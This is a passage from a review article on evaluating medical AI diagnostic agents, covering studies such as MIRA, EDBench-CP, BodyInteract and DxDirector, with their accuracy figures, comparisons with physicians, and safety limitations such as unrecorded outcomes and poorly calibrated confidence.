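| D | 39 | 14 (35.9%) | 8 (20.5%) |
| All | 125 | 42 (33.6%) | 31 (24.8%) |

Physician C accounts for seven of the 11 extra misses. The researchers had already dropped 55 of C's 100 submissions for haste or too few requests, so C's remaining answers may not reflect careful work either. Without C, the physicians missed 29.7% and the agent 25.7%, a difference too small to show which did better with 101 patients.

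The conditions also put the physicians at a disadvantage. They read machine translations of American records in an unfamiliar interface and wrote their diagnoses in Chinese, which a program translated back for grading. In a check of 25 answers, grading the English translation instead of the Chinese raised the score by an average of 0.24 points. Each physician also saw different patients, so differences between their scores in the table could reflect skill or the difficulty of the cases. The comparison suggests that the task is hard for people too, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent would be safer than a doctor who can see the patient.

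### Hospital cases from 2024 to 2026

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built a simulator from the records of 2,400 hospital patients with one of four abdominal diseases and had models request findings from it. They concluded that the models of the time were not reliable enough to manage complex cases on their own.

Zhang and colleagues have since reported 83.8% accuracy on these cases for an agent based on Qwen-3.5 and 81.2% for one based on GLM-4.5-Air. The best earlier result for an open-weight model was 70.5%. Every patient has one of the four diseases, so these scores don't measure how an agent handles someone whose abdominal pain has a harmless cause or a rarer dangerous one.

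MIRA, the agent in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, questions a simulated patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs, requests operations and arranges admission, all inside a copy of an electronic health record. Its accuracy on 574 emergency cases covering eight diseases averaged 88.9%, and ranged from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis.

On 311 of these cases, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group made up mostly of junior doctors. For pulmonary embolism, the most time-critical of the eight diseases, the difference was marginal. The physicians worked in Germany, where emergency medicine is not a separate specialty, so the study doesn't compare MIRA with emergency specialists.

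MIRA was more accurate than the board-certified physicians but ordered more blood tests, requesting about 51% of the blood values in the original records compared with their 28%. It ordered slightly less imaging than they did, so its higher accuracy didn't depend on more scans.

The study also directly tested one safety decision, whether to admit a patient or send them home. A modified version of MIRA made this choice for 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism. It admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed and nine of the 42 who didn't. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer than sending home one who needs a bed, but it would strain a hospital with few free beds. With only 38 patients who needed admission, the result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%.

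An average can also hide differences between groups of patients. Zhang and colleagues found lower accuracy in older patients than in younger adults, both on Hager's cases and on cases derived from MIRA's. An agent with a good overall error rate could therefore be least reliable for the patients most at risk. Zhang and colleagues can't say whether the difference comes from the model, the records or more complicated illness.

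### What recorded cases can't show

These hospital studies use records of the care that patients actually received, so they can't show what would have happened after a different workup. Suppose an agent skips the CT scan and tells the woman with chest pain to go home. In the record, her doctors found the clot and treated it. A benchmark can mark the agent's diagnosis as wrong, but it can't show whether she would have died, recovered or come back the next day. The studies therefore record dangerous answers rather than injuries, and how often such answers would injure patients is unknown.

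Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can't credit sensible requests that follow a route the original doctors didn't take. Some cases can't be solved from the record because the decisive finding came from another hospital or from something a doctor saw but didn't write down. The discharge diagnosis may also be wrong.

The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* makes a similar point, that the recorded steps are only one of many valid routes to a diagnosis. It also describes two choices that limit what the study can say about safety:

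- The simulator releases only the earliest result of each test. This prevents the agent from seeing the effects of later treatment, but it also means the agent can't watch a troponin rise or see a patient get worse.
- The researchers removed a very small number of cases where the key evidence was missing. That is fair to the agent and the physicians, but those are cases where a safe agent should say that it can't make a diagnosis.

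EDBench-CP includes only patients who were admitted to the hospital. Most emergency departments also see many people with chest pain who can safely go home, and an agent that over-diagnoses would do much of its harm among them. The simulator tracks time, but delays don't affect the patient's condition, so an agent can keep ordering the same unavailable scan until step 20 while a man with a torn aorta remains stable.

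Another limitation is that the tested models are old, and current ones would probably do better. All ten models in EDBench-CP are open-weight and trail the strongest systems of December 2026. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA and AMIE, a medical agent from Google, also run on outdated base models. KlinikeBench tested newer models, but its all-or-nothing scores don't provide a dangerous-miss rate.

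### Patients who get worse while the agent thinks

In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a training program for medical students in which virtual patients deteriorate without treatment. The agent views screenshots, listens to breathing sounds, orders tests and gives treatment. It has 20 minutes to stabilise the patient and hand over care. Test results take time to arrive, and time also passes while the model reasons.

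The agent worked through each case 60 times. The table compares it with medical students on three emergencies: pneumonia, stroke and heart failure.

| | Agent (180 runs) | Students (14,613 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the case | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Average time | 303 seconds | 484 seconds |
| Correct diagnosis | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Recommended communication with the patient | 22% | 62% |

The agent was about as accurate as the students but more likely to complete the case. This contrast was greatest in the pneumonia case, where the agent chose the expected diagnosis in only 55% of runs, compared with 94% for students, yet completed the case more often (88.3% against 77.8%). It often answered "sepsis", a dangerous reaction to infection, and named pneumonia as the source in its notes. In the run that Meincke and colleagues describe in detail, it gave oxygen, antibiotics and fluids, which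 the patient needed under either diagnosis. The agent's low accuracy overstated the harm in this case, but accuracy can also understate harm, as when an agent misses an embolism.

The agent's speed is harder to interpret because it could issue commands directly, while people had to find each action in a complicated set of menus. An experienced emergency physician ran out of time in the heart failure case, mostly because of those menus. Some students may also have used different time limits.

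The agent treated patients quickly, but its tests cost an average of $660 in the two emergencies that the physician completed, compared with $346 for the physician's. The agent also skipped most of the recommended conversation with the patient. It still succeeded in the simulator, but a real patient might have mentioned an allergy or a blood thinner during that conversation.

### An agent that questioned real patients

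In *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on people with dizziness at five hospitals in China. The agent, based on DeepSeek-R1, chose its questions one at a time, and a nurse read each one aloud and typed in the reply. The agent had no examination findings or test results, while the specialists who made the reference diagnosis could use both.

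The agent agreed with the specialist in 140 of 176 patients (79.5%).

| Specialist's diagnosis | Agent agreed |
|---|---|
| Benign positional vertigo (brief spells set off by moving the head) | 43 of 44 |
| Ménière disease (an inner-ear disorder) | 27 of 30 |
| Vestibular migraine | 32 of 45 |
| Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (a long-lasting unsteadiness) | 19 of 28 |
| All other diagnoses | 19 of 29 |

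The study is good evidence that an agent can take a useful history from real people, who give vague and inconsistent answers. Its evidence on safety is weaker. The specialists didn't see the agent's answer, so it couldn't affect anyone's care. That was a sensible precaution, but it means the study doesn't show whether the agent would improve a doctor's decisions. The agent also couldn't order tests, so the study doesn't measure unnecessary testing.

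The stopping rule is a further limitation. Lu and colleagues instructed the agent to give a definite diagnosis instead of deferring. They then excluded 14 patients for whom the specialists had reached only a probable diagnosis or none, the patients for whom a definite answer would have been hardest to justify. They also excluded 11 sessions in which staff had entered more than one patient's conversation into the same record. In routine care, a patient could receive another's diagnosis because of that mistake, and no simulator in this field tests for it.

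### Answers that a clinician can check

A doctor reviewing an agent's answer can catch an error only if the evidence behind the answer is visible. *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter agent designed to make that evidence visible. The agent directs the workup and requests examinations and tests from a physician. Its final summary marks which steps the model reasoned through and which the physician performed, and it can attach medical literature to each step. A separate model checks for signs of high risk, and the physician can take over at any time.

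A diagnosis with cited evidence is a better basis for review than a bare diagnosis. A cited article can support a general claim, such as that leg swelling suggests a clot, but the doctor still has to confirm that this patient's leg is swollen. Xu and colleagues' training may also discourage thorough testing. When two approaches reach an equally correct answer, the one that requires more from the physician gets a lower reward. Every examination and test needs the physician, so the agent may learn to skip a test that would only have confirmed its answer, even though that test may be the most useful one for a doctor checking the answer.

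A model's confidence scores are a poor substitute for evidence that a doctor can see. When Zhang and colleagues removed the written history from their simulated patient, which could then give unreliable answers, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. In the pneumonia cases, the model's internal confidence and the certainty of its wording both rose as its accuracy fell, which would have given a doctor more reason to trust the model's answers.

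Agreement between repeated runs was a better guide to accuracy, because the two fell together. But an agent can repeat the same mistake across runs. On published case reports, one agent consistently diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland.

Meincke and colleagues are more optimistic about the agent's confidence, but their main evidence doesn't support that optimism. They report that whenever the agent gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 60%, that diagnosis ranked first. This must happen because the probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves at most 40% for any other diagnosis. Since a doctor doesn't know the true diagnosis in advance, the useful figure would be how often the agent's leading diagnosis is right when the agent gives it a probability of 80%.

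Human review also has to continue after the system goes into use. Zhang and colleagues note that regulatory frameworks emphasise control over changes to AI software throughout its life. In their system, a small language model judges whether repeated diagnoses agree. At a fixed threshold of 0.85, replacing only that model raised the share of cases the agent handled alone from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. A hospital that made such an update without recalibrating the threshold would send fewer patients to a doctor, perhaps unintentionally.
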